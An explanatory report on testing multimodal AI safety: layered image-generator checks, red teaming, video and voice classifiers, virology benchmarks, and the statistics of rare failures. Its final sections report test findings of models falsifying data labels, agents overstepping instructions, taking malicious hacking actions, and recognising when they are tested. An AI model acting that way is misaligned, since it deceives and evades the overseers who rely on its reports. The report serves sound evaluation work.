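Human recordings are hard to collect. Only half of the RedVox volunteers agreed to let the researchers release their recordings, and 61.5% were uncomfortable publishing their voice saying harmful things. Many feared being recognised. This helps explain why so many tests use synthetic speech. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models. Eleven had a safety evaluation that stated its languages, and only three of those covered languages beyond English.

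Three of the seven audio safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compare also cover video, which adds the problem of timing. A tester can convert an image test to video by showing each picture for a few seconds, but that won't test whether the model follows events in order. A warning sign that appears briefly may fall between sampled frames, so the tester should ask a neutral question to check that the model detected it before scoring the model's judgement.

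## How generated images, video and speech are tested

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a local politician and asks ChatGPT for a picture of her in handcuffs. If ChatGPT declines, the request may have been stopped before the image generator started or after it finished. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April, describes the steps a request goes through.

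1. Text classifiers check the request. If they find that it breaks OpenAI's policies, ChatGPT refuses and the generator never receives it.
2. Another model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, checks the wording and the uploaded photograph. It can also stop the request.
3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The checking model examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

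When step 1 or 2 blocks a request, the generator never makes a picture, so nobody can tell whether it would have made a convincing fake arrest or a harmless cartoon. When step 4 blocks it, the picture exists but the user never sees it. An outsider whose 1,000 requests are all blocked therefore hasn't learned what the generator would do if somebody got past the checks.

### The arithmetic of two checks

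OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its policies, to find out what its checks were stopping. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out which of the bad pictures the prompt check and the image check would each have caught.

OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few bad pictures that OpenAI repeated prompts to collect more, making 6,944 attempts in all.

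| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both checks caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image check caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither check caught | 27 | 58 |
| Share of bad pictures caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of attempts that ended in an unsafe picture | 0.87% | 0.84% |

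In standard mode, the image check caught 598 of the 685 bad pictures and the prompt check caught 60 more, which left 27. The checks missed about three times as large a share of the bad pictures in thinking mode, yet the final result was almost the same:

unsafe share of attempts = share of pictures that break policy × share of those that both checks miss

The share of pictures that broke policy and got past the checks was 0.220 × 0.039 in standard mode and 0.067 × 0.125 in thinking mode, or a little under 1% in both. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures, so the checks have less to catch. The bad pictures that remain are probably harder to catch, because a request that misleads one reasoning model may well mislead another. Thinking mode would still be much safer if someone found a way around the checks, since only 6.7% of its pictures broke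 policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

A tester has to run both checks on the same pictures to find out how many bad pictures get past both. Testing them on different sets gives only an estimate, which assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 bad pictures and the image check missed 87, which gives an estimate of about 20 missed by both. The actual number was 27, a difference that could be chance. In thinking mode, the estimate is 56 and the actual number was 58. But two checks with a shared weakness could miss far more than the estimate.

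The figures have some weaknesses. Because 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112, OpenAI may have repeated some prompts more often than others, which could raise or lower the thinking-mode rates. Ten judgements by the same grader reduce careless errors, but a picture still counts as safe if the grader and the checking model both fail to recognise a hate symbol in it. The card also doesn't report how often the checks block harmless requests.

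### What a tester needs to measure each layer

An outsider with an ordinary account could have reproduced only the last row of the table. She could have sent the 3,112 prompts, received about 27 unsafe pictures and counted the refusals. A generator that made 685 unsafe pictures but had good checks would have looked much the same to her as one that made far fewer but had poor checks.

To measure the layers separately, she would need:

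- the generator with all blocking turned off, so that she can see the pictures users don't get;
- each check's verdict on the same requests and pictures;
- the policy that the checks enforce, and graders who don't work for the developer;
- a set of harmless requests, to count the ones that the checks block by mistake.

A generator whose output isn't blocked by filters is the hardest of these to give testers access to, because it may produce pictures that are illegal to possess. The filters' verdicts are much easier to share. Charnock and colleagues proposed a scheme of access levels in which AL2 already includes the filters' responses. A developer could also generate the pictures on its own servers, give the tester the verdicts on all of them, and let her grade only those that are legal to view.

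OpenAI has since published less about the separate layers. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, combines the checks into one figure for blocked pictures, though it separates the results by subject. When prompts sought sexual pictures, the version called Sunburst produced a safe picture 10.4% of the time, and the checks blocked 89.1% of attempts. For hate, it produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time. A failure of the checks would therefore matter far more for sexual content.

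Some of the categories are small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the drop from 2.56% unsafe for Images 2.0 to zero for Images 2.5 would mean one fewer unsafe picture. Even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

The September card also gives an unsafe rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, nearly twice the April figure, with no explanation for the change. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have been different. In tests of Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November, OpenAI found that 1.72% of 3,077 difficult prompts led to an unsafe, unblocked picture from Sunburst and 2.14% from the faster version, Flare, according to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall between these versions and the 2.5 versions. Comparing the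 headline rates from the three cards would suggest a decline in safety that may not exist.

OpenAI points out that none of these rates applies to ordinary requests, but at its scale even a low failure rate can produce many unsafe images. Users make 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 were as difficult as the test prompts, users would see nearly 7,000 unsafe images a week at a failure rate of 1.72%.

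### Outside red teaming of GPT-4o's pictures

OpenAI published a rate of needless refusals for GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, and outsiders had a large part in that test. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), staff first tested what the model could do and used the results to choose subjects for further testing. Vetted testers from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testers to AI developers, then tried to make the model produce forbidden images, and could use jailbreaks to do so.

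OpenAI converted thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands of artificial conversations from its policies and wrote prompts that resembled real use. It scored each set twice, first with only the checks on prompts and pictures, and then with ChatGPT's language model also able to refuse requests before they reached the generator.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe pictures, checks only | Unsafe pictures, with chat refusals | Needless refusals, checks only | Needless refusals, with chat refusals |
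|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic requests | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the language model refuse requests prevented about a third of the unsafe pictures but more than doubled the number of needless refusals. That increase might be justified to prevent fake nudes but not to prevent cartoon violence.

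OpenAI became more confident because human and artificial attacks produced similar results. But the realistic requests led to unsafe pictures more than twice as often as the red teamers' prompts did. OpenAI may have already used the red teamers' attacks to improve its safeguards, or ordinary wording may have made the problem harder to detect. Replaying old conversations also tests a product less severely than a live attacker would, because a live attacker changes her next message when the last one fails.

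The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention no outside red teamers, though OpenAI may have used some without reporting it. The only expert the cards mention is a bioweapons specialist, who found that a few Images 2.0 pictures might help a novice.

One of the tests in the 2025 addendum needs no special access at all. OpenAI asked for pictures of people without specifying their gender or race, such as "a doctor", and repeated each prompt 20 times. When the prompt called for one person, GPT-4o drew a man 79% of the time, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3. OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of balance that is 0 if every picture shows the same gender and 1 for an even split. GPT-4o scored 0.27, but a 79–21 split across all the pictures would give a much higher figure:

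−0.79 log₂ 0.79 − 0.21 log₂ 0.21 ≈ 0.74

OpenAI probably averaged the entropy over prompts. If so, GPT-4o drew almost only men for some prompts and almost only women for others, which the overall split between men and women hides. Consistent with this, 54% of the prompts produced the same gender all 20 times.

Outsiders can also judge picture quality quickly. Images 2.0 led the public Image Arena leaderboard within 12 hours of launch, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. On the Elo scale, that lead would mean that people preferred its picture to Nano Banana 2's about 80% of the time. Comparing pictures this way could not have measured the model's separate safeguards.

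### Grading an answer drawn in a picture

OpenAI also has to decide whether an image generator is capable enough in biology or hacking to be dangerous. In April it ruled out a meaningful hacking risk from Images 2.0 without testing it, reasoning that image models can't write and run code. In September it tested Images 2.5 with questions from its evaluations of language models. It prompted the generator to put its working and a final answer in an image, then graded only the answer, by the usual criteria. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached its "High" threshold for biology or hacking, but did not publish the scores.

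This is a clever way to reuse an existing test, and it would detect a generator that could draw the solution to a hard problem. But it could easily understate ability, because a generator that knows the answer may still draw it wrongly. A generator that gets each character right 99.5% of the time has only a 37% chance of drawing a 200-character command without a mistake. A single picture also has much less room for intermediate steps than a language model gets. Hacking often takes many attempts, with the result checked after each one, and a single picture doesn't allow that.

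The working that an image generator draws may not help it reach the answer. A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can affect what follows. An image generator that forms the whole picture at once might draw something that resembles working while the answer forms at the same time. OpenAI could check by running the questions with and without the space for working.

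A tester can easily measure copying mistakes by giving the generator the correct answers and asking it to draw them. If it draws 80% of them correctly and gets 40% of the test questions right, its score without copying mistakes may be about 50%. The September card describes no such control.

The method also tests what a model knows more than how useful its pictures are. A novice might learn more from a clear diagram of equipment than from a correct answer to an exam question, and a generator that does badly on exams could still draw good diagrams. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had asked for diagrams and had its specialist judge them, which is closer to the actual danger. OpenAI sensibly kept its biological safeguards on Images 2.5 despite the reassuring result.

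### Video

OpenAI gave outside testers in nine countries access to Sora, its first video generator, from September to December 2024, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). They tested more than 15,000 generated results. Earlier that year, OpenAI had tested a version without the product's safeguards.

The testers found that medical, science-fiction and fantasy settings weakened the protection against sexual content. They also took the most worrying video they had produced and used Sora's editing tools to push it further. This sometimes led to forbidden material that no single prompt could produce, which a test that grades one prompt and one video at a time would have missed.

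Sora's output classifiers for child safety examined two frames per second, or 40 frames of a 20-second video. Something that appears for a tenth of a second has about a 20% chance of falling on one of those frames. Checking more frames would fix that, but it wouldn't help when the harm is in the movement. For example, each frame of a slap may show only a hand near a face, which looks harmless.

ChatGPT's image generator, Images 2.6, makes animated GIFs by drawing a sheet of consecutive frames (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). Arab 48 reports that OpenAI restricts some GIFs more tightly than still pictures and accepts that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. The companies that Mediasat says tried Images 2.6 before launch, including the photo editor Picsart, have their own image products. They could judge whether a mascot moved smoothly,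 but they had little reason to look for violations such as a slap.

OpenAI tested the output checks for Sora 2, which generates video with matching sound, by running thousands of red-team prompts through a helpful-only version of the model, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It then ran the checks on the videos' frames, captions and audio transcripts. This is a good way to test the checks by themselves because the model's refusals can't reduce the number of bad videos available for testing.

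For violence and gore, the checks missed 4.9% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless ones. For self-harm, they missed only 0.3% of unsafe videos but wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. A stricter setting for violence would probably catch more unsafe videos but also block more harmless ones, such as war films and boxing matches.

A fake recording of a mayor cancelling an election could have the same transcript as an actor reading those lines in a comedy, so the transcript alone would not distinguish them. At launch, OpenAI dealt with the danger of such fakes mostly by blocking videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo, and by not letting users make videos of public figures from text.

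Outsiders can no longer check these results on the product. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and planned to shut down the API on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Meanwhile, xAI and Google kept working on video, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports. Sora 2's results can't substitute for results from their models, because a check that works on one company's videos may fail on another's.

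### Copied voices

OpenAI uses two safeguards against voice copying in GPT-4o. It trained the model on examples that use the chosen preset voice, and it added a classifier that ends a conversation when the voice changes. To test the classifier, OpenAI used clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. The classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. In English, 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96).

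The share of correct alarms in real use could differ from 96%, because precision depends on how common the fault is. If half the test clips were in the wrong voice, the published figures would imply a false alarm on about 4.2% of the good clips. At that rate, if the voice went wrong in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations, the classifier would correctly end those 100 and wrongly end about 4,200 others. The false-alarm rate could be far lower with a different mix of test clips, but OpenAI did not publish the mix, so readers can't calculate the rate.

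The perfect detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many clips were tested. A classifier that misses 1% of copied voices has about a 5% chance of detecting all 300 in a set of 300.

An app can hold back a picture until a check has finished, but a voice assistant that waited for the end of every reply would be tiresome to talk to. OpenAI's classifier therefore checks speech as GPT-4o produces it. If the classifier takes three seconds to detect a copied voice, the user may hear three seconds of it. A tester should measure that delay as well as the detection rate, and needs the original audio to do so.

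GPT-Live also uses checks during the conversation, which OpenAI says can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Red teamers found that GPT-Live followed the policy on copied voices even with these checks off, so their finding is better evidence about the model than a test of the whole product would be. The finding may not hold for later versions, such as GPT-Live-1.1, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate card.

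Recognising a speaker is a different ability from copying one, and testing it requires both requests the model should refuse and requests it may answer. GPT-4o should refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence, but it may name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify him. Training raised the share of permitted requests it answered correctly from 70% to 83%.

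Outsiders can test one of OpenAI's voice safeguards, an inaudible watermark called SynthID, without the company's help. Supported GPT-Live audio has carried the watermark since 31 July 2026, and OpenAI offers a public tool and an API that detect it. A researcher could generate 1,000 clips, compress them or play them over a telephone line, and use the tool to count how many still have a detectable watermark.

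## Abilities that text-only testing misses

A model's ability to read images could matter a great deal in laboratory biology and in working out where a photograph was taken. When OpenAI released GPT-4's image input in 2023, it thought the danger in both areas was limited. The evidence on biology has changed a lot since then.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the laboratory

OpenAI carried over its original assessment of GPT-4's ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the version that could read images. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the 2023 system card that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in these areas, so they were not a key focus of the image red teaming. This reasoning is slightly circular, because the judgement discouraged the tests that might have shown it to be wrong.

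The red teamers' findings mostly support the judgement for that model. GPT-4 could extract complex information from specialised scientific figures, but it misidentified drugs such as fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. It occasionally recognised toxic mushrooms. Anyone who relied on it in a laboratory would have made many mistakes. But a judgement that depends on a model's mistakes should be rechecked whenever a better model comes out.

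A year later, GPT-4o still read scientific images inconsistently. OpenAI reported that it could sometimes identify a protein family from a picture of its structure, or recognise contamination in a bacterial culture. It often made mistakes when copying text from figures, especially scientific terms and genetic sequences, and it struggled with figures that had several panels. OpenAI based its "low" rating for biological threats on text tests, such as the trial in which experts and novices answered questions with the model's help. The rating may well have been right, because the model read figures so unreliably, but those tests couldn't have detected an improvement in figure reading.

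### How virologists wrote the test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can detect such an improvement. It covers the practical advice that virologists usually get from colleagues, for example by showing them a picture of some cells and asking what went wrong. SecureBio explains how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience; they averaged nearly six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio left out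 general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. Under SecureBio's preferred scoring, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

The rule also lowers the scores of people who know the subject well. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of getting credit for a question with n statements is

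pⁿ

With six statements per question, a person who judges 78% of statements correctly gets credit for only 23% of the questions, while one who judges 90% correctly gets credit for 53%. A fairly modest difference in how often people or models judge a statement correctly can therefore produce a large difference in their VCT scores.

SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions matched to their own expertise, and was surprised that they averaged only 22.1%. Its explanation is that each correct answer represents the consensus of several virologists, which one person often fails to reach alone, while a model has learned from the writings of the whole field. In practice a virologist would ask a few colleagues before deciding, so the test compares a model with one expert's judgement, which is a lower standard than the judgement of a good laboratory.

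### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Score on the full VCT | Share of experts it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | About 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 57.8%, leaving out refusals | Not stated |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. SecureBio discovered this only about a year later, when it had a test that could measure the ability. In the meantime, anyone with access to the model could have photographed a failed experiment and asked for advice. OpenAI published its low rating for GPT-4o during that year. The two results are compatible, because they concern different models and OpenAI was assessing help with a biological threat, but they show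 how long an ability can go unmeasured after release.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off, and refused none of the questions. According to SecureBio, it was the second model to outperform every expert who took the test, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without the Codex coding agent, beating every expert and every model tested before it, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra then set another record in tests OpenAI published in September.

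The exact size of the latest gain is uncertain because testers treat refusals differently. In OpenAI's own run, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer and 63.1% if it counts as a right one. The difference implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out gives

0.558 ÷ (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60%

SecureBio also leaves out refusals, but its score for the pre-release version was 57.8%. All of these scoring methods are reasonable, and the choice between them can change the score by more than the difference between one model and the next.

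Older results are even harder to compare. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) used 350 questions from SecureBio and gave the average human score as 40%. A model that scored 44% would be only 4 percentage points above that baseline, but it would score about twice the 22.1% baseline that OpenAI uses now.

OpenAI now formally uses the VCT in its safety decisions. It treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may be able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reasons that laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles novices face. It uses four tests to assess this risk and describes only the VCT as multimodal. GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of the four, including the VCT, and OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology. The company says further studies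 of people working in laboratories could change this conclusion.

### The text-only questions

A tester limited to text could use only 101 of the 322 questions, or 31%. SecureBio charts GPT-5.5's result on those questions separately, but its overall score is enough to set a minimum for the other 221, which have images. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the whole test, or about 167 correct answers. Even if it had answered all 101 text questions correctly, it would have needed 66 of the questions with images, or 30%, which is above the experts' average of 22.1% on the whole test. A more realistic 60% on the text questions would imply about 48% on the ones with images.

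SecureBio has since produced a second version, VCT-v2, with 107 text-only questions and 172 that need images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives text-only results for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and 12 other models.

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | Original VCT, subsets of the full test | 22.1% |
| Virologists | VCT-v2, text only | 21.1% |
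| GPT-6 Astra | VCT-v2, full test | 57.7%, leaving out refusals |
| GLM-5.2 | VCT-v2, text only | 56.4% |
| Beam | VCT-v2, text only | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 have almost equal scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but GLM-5.2's score covers only the 38% of questions without images. If it got no credit for the questions with images, it would score about 22% on the full test, close to the average virologist's score. Reflection AI warns readers not to treat its text-only results as scores on the complete benchmark. Other developers should do the same, because readers could easily mistake a text-only "VCT score" for a score on the full test.

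The virologists' two averages are only a point apart, which gives no sign that images made the questions harder for people, but this is weak evidence because the averages come from different versions of the test. A gap between models' scores on the full test and on the text-only part wouldn't prove that models read pictures badly either. The questions with images might be harder for another reason, such as virologists tending to include pictures when a problem is unusual.

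The gap also does not show that images add risk. SecureBio says the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, since it covers only standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes. A correct answer about a photograph is more dangerous than one about text only if the photograph lets someone get help that she couldn't have got by typing.

### Removing the picture

A tester can measure what images contribute by asking the same questions with and without them. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of cell biology based on research papers, includes this comparison on 300 questions with six options each. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 57.3% correctly with the images and 34.7% without them. The images therefore added nearly 23 points, but even without them the model scored about twice the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

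It presumably got some of those answers from general knowledge and some from clues in the wording. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, 2025) describes the second problem in a test about microscope images. Standard ways of converting open questions into multiple-choice ones introduced clues that let models do well without really using the picture. Software then rewrote the questions to remove the clues. Some of the VCT's image questions may have the same weakness. SecureBio's check that non-experts couldn't find the answers online helps, but a model with expert knowledge might still work out which statements are true without looking at the image.

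Images can also make a model do worse. On the chemistry problems in *ChemArgus* (2026), images raised three models' scores on the whole problem by 0.4 to 2.0 points and lowered four models' scores by 6.5 to 7.7. The study attributes the difference to how well each model reads pictures. A text-only test could therefore understate or overstate how capable a model is when people send it photographs.

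The obvious next experiment is to rerun the VCT's 221 image questions twice, once without the pictures and once with blank ones, since a blank attachment can change how a model responds. A large drop in score both times would show that the model was using the images, while a small drop would suggest that the questions mostly test knowledge that a text-only test could measure.

A model may also score highly because it saw a published figure, and discussion of it, in training. To avoid this, SecureBio showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study. The model correctly interpreted both figures and their significance, and its reading was more complete than GPT-5.4's. Two figures are far too few to give an accuracy rate, but the result is still useful evidence because the model is very unlikely to have memorised the figures.

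### Would image input help a novice?

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask the kind of question in the VCT. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where an experiment fails and she needs an expert. Image input strengthens that reply, because someone who can't describe what is wrong with a culture can still take a picture of it.

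This is a good reason to test models with images, but it doesn't measure the danger. To do that, researchers would have to give some beginners a model that accepts photographs and others the same model with text only, then compare their results on harmless laboratory work. An ordinary trial, which compares people with and without AI help, couldn't separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the advice.

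Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio, write in *2025 in Review* that it remains an open question how benchmark results translate into real-world risk. Their admission is more credible because SecureBio licenses its tests to leading AI companies and so has an interest in people taking the scores seriously. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and a part in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the EU's AI Office, so both agencies could probably get access to biology tests with images without writing their own.

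OpenAI's 2023 footnote may have been correct about GPT-4, but its claim is no longer a safe assumption for new models, which can outperform individual virologists on a test where most questions include a picture. Nobody has shown how much of the danger, if any, comes from the pictures.

### Diagrams from an image generator

Findings about image generators can't by themselves refute the 2023 judgement, which was about image input.

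OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts it wrote to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. Its bioweapons expert found a limited number of the results accurate enough that they might help a novice do this. OpenAI did not say how many pictures the expert examined, so readers can't tell what share were that accurate.

OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its checking model apply the policy to every input and output. On 772 images in this risk category, the checking model was about as accurate as OpenAI's equivalent systems for text. The company also looks for patterns of misuse across conversations and suspends some of the accounts involved.

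The finding shows a problem with checking only text, because a company could block a dangerous written explanation and still let its model give the same information in a picture. It doesn't show that a diagram is more helpful than written instructions, because the system card doesn't compare the pictures with what a language model would have written about the same subjects.

Five months later, neither version of Images 2.5 reached the High threshold when OpenAI had them draw their answers to biology questions. That result doesn't refute the expert's finding, which came from looking at diagrams. OpenAI could check whether the original concern still applies by giving Images 2.5 the same prompts used with Images 2.0.

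### Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph may show a famous tower or a street sign, or only road markings, a few trees and the style of the roofs. A tester who describes the photograph in words has to choose which details to mention, so she can't learn whether the model would have noticed the road markings on its own.

OpenAI used public sets of photographs to test GPT-4's "broad geolocation", such as naming the city. It reported that the model usually couldn't be more specific than that, which made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

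Identifying just the city where a photograph was taken can put someone in danger. A woman who has fled a violent partner may have to move again if he learns which city she lives in. Someone who already knows where a person works, or which school her children attend, may need only the city to find her. A model that can search the web could also read part of a shop's name in a photograph and look up its branches. GPT-6 Astra can browse, so a realistic test of it would include a search tool.

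OpenAI included geolocation among the subjects that red teamers covered for GPT-4o. According to the system card, OpenAI's evaluation of the model's text and vision found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards, so the city-level limit remained part of the company's account of the risk in August 2024. It would be unwise to apply that limit to the models of 2026. Models' progress in virology shows how quickly a 2023 finding about image input can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that models have become better at locating photographs.

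Outsiders can test this ability much more easily than virology. SecureBio needed 68 virologists to write its questions, while anyone with an account and some holiday photographs already has the questions and answers. Customers can test the ability on the day of release even if the developer hasn't. Their examples would probably exaggerate how often the model succeeds, since people are more likely to share a startling success than a wrong guess.

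A proper test would use new photographs, which the model couldn't have seen in training, and remove the GPS coordinates that phones often store in the file. It would include ordinary streets and the insides of homes as well as landmarks. It would also need a helpful-only model.

When a test asks a model where a photograph was taken, checking only whether it names the right city is too coarse, because a model that can identify the street gets the same mark as one that can't. Measuring the distance between the guess and the true location is better, but the average distance can mislead. If a model places nine photographs within 100 metres and the tenth 9,000 kilometres away, its average error is about 900 kilometres, which makes it seem harmless even though it located nine of the ten almost exactly. Testers should instead report the share of photographs that the model places within 100 metres,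 one kilometre and 25 kilometres.

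## What limited access leaves unknown

OpenAI built GPT-4o to take in any combination of text, images, audio and video, and to produce any combination of text, images and audio. That allows 15 combinations of inputs (2⁴ − 1) and 7 of outputs (2³ − 1), which make 105 possible pairings, including a written question with a written answer.

### Why the 105 pairings don't count equally

Going by the phases that OpenAI describes, GPT-4o's external red teamers could test at most 51 of the pairings. The third group could use any combination of text, images and audio as input and as output, which gives 49 pairings (7 input combinations × 7 output combinations). The fourth group added two pairings with video input and speech output. The remaining 54 pairings all involve video input.

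Untested combinations of input and output matter less when people rarely use them or can't use them yet. Few people will ever send a video with a typed note and want a picture and a spoken comment back. If no product offers a combination, its failures can't hurt customers until the developer enables it. Spoken conversation deserves a lot of testing because GPT-4o imitated its users' voices in such conversations, and typed tests can't reveal that fault. Photographs with typed questions also deserve it because people send them all the time.

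The count also leaves out differences within a pairing, such as the difference between a ten-second question and an hour-long call in speech to speech. Length can matter a lot, as OpenAI found in tests of dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI doubled the number of tasks between a dot's first job and its last from five to ten, the share of samples in which the dot moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

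GPT-6 Astra takes in text and images and produces only text, so it has three pairings of input and output. A text-only test covers a third of them, compared with less than 1% of GPT-4o's. Counting pairings helps testers find what a test plan left out, but they still have to judge how much each omission matters. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that the test is 35 times as informative.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

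Even a pairing that outsiders have tested can contain failures that they never saw. Suppose a failure happens in a fraction p of attempts, and one attempt has no effect on the next. Each attempt misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to one tester making 100 attempts, 65 testers making 100 attempts each, and 25,000 uses. The 100 attempts are hypothetical. The 65 testers match the size of each of GPT-4o's last two groups of red teamers, and 25,000 is the number of uses a day that Be My Eyes users reached in September 2023.

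| How often the failure happens | One tester, 100 attempts | 65 testers, 6,500 attempts | 25,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 48% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 22% |

The 65 testers together have a slightly less than even chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. They would need about 460 attempts each to raise that chance to 95%.

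The last column gives the chance that the failure happens, which is higher than the chance that somebody notices it. If users notice only one failure in ten, the 92% falls to 22%, just as if the failure were ten times rarer. Blind users could well miss that many wrong descriptions. An expert who checks every answer can therefore learn more from 6,500 attempts than a company learns from a day of ordinary use.

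Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how much the number of runs matters. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the newer model only 100 times, it would have had a 16% chance of seeing even one falsification, and could easily have reported that the problem was gone.

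OpenAI can estimate how often some failures happen in practice by replaying real work. It had GPT-6 Astra redo the last part of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 34 cases, the true rate of such flags on similar tasks probably lies between 0.04% and 0.09%. Outside evaluators have no comparable store of conversations. To do the same for a voice assistant, they would need recordings of thousands of people's calls, and the developer would have good privacy reasons not to share them.

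### What a clean result rules out

If testers see no failures at all, they can still work out how common the failure might be. They look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The 95% upper bound is therefore about

p ≈ 3/n

After 6,500 attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 2,170. At that rate, 25,000 uses a day would produce about 12 failures. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the 65 testers could not rule out a rate that high.

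The formula is useful for checking percentages that look more precise than they are. OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" for dots across 151 tasks that included misleading hints. With that many tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as 2%.

Both formulas apply only if the attempts resemble actual use, which is often doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Because the wording changed the rate so much, neither figure is the rate for hacking tasks in general.

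The model's reasoning can also show that it has recognised a test. Apollo found this in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. That seems right, because good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence if the model might act differently when nothing suggests a test.

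### Experts, and prompts that resemble one another

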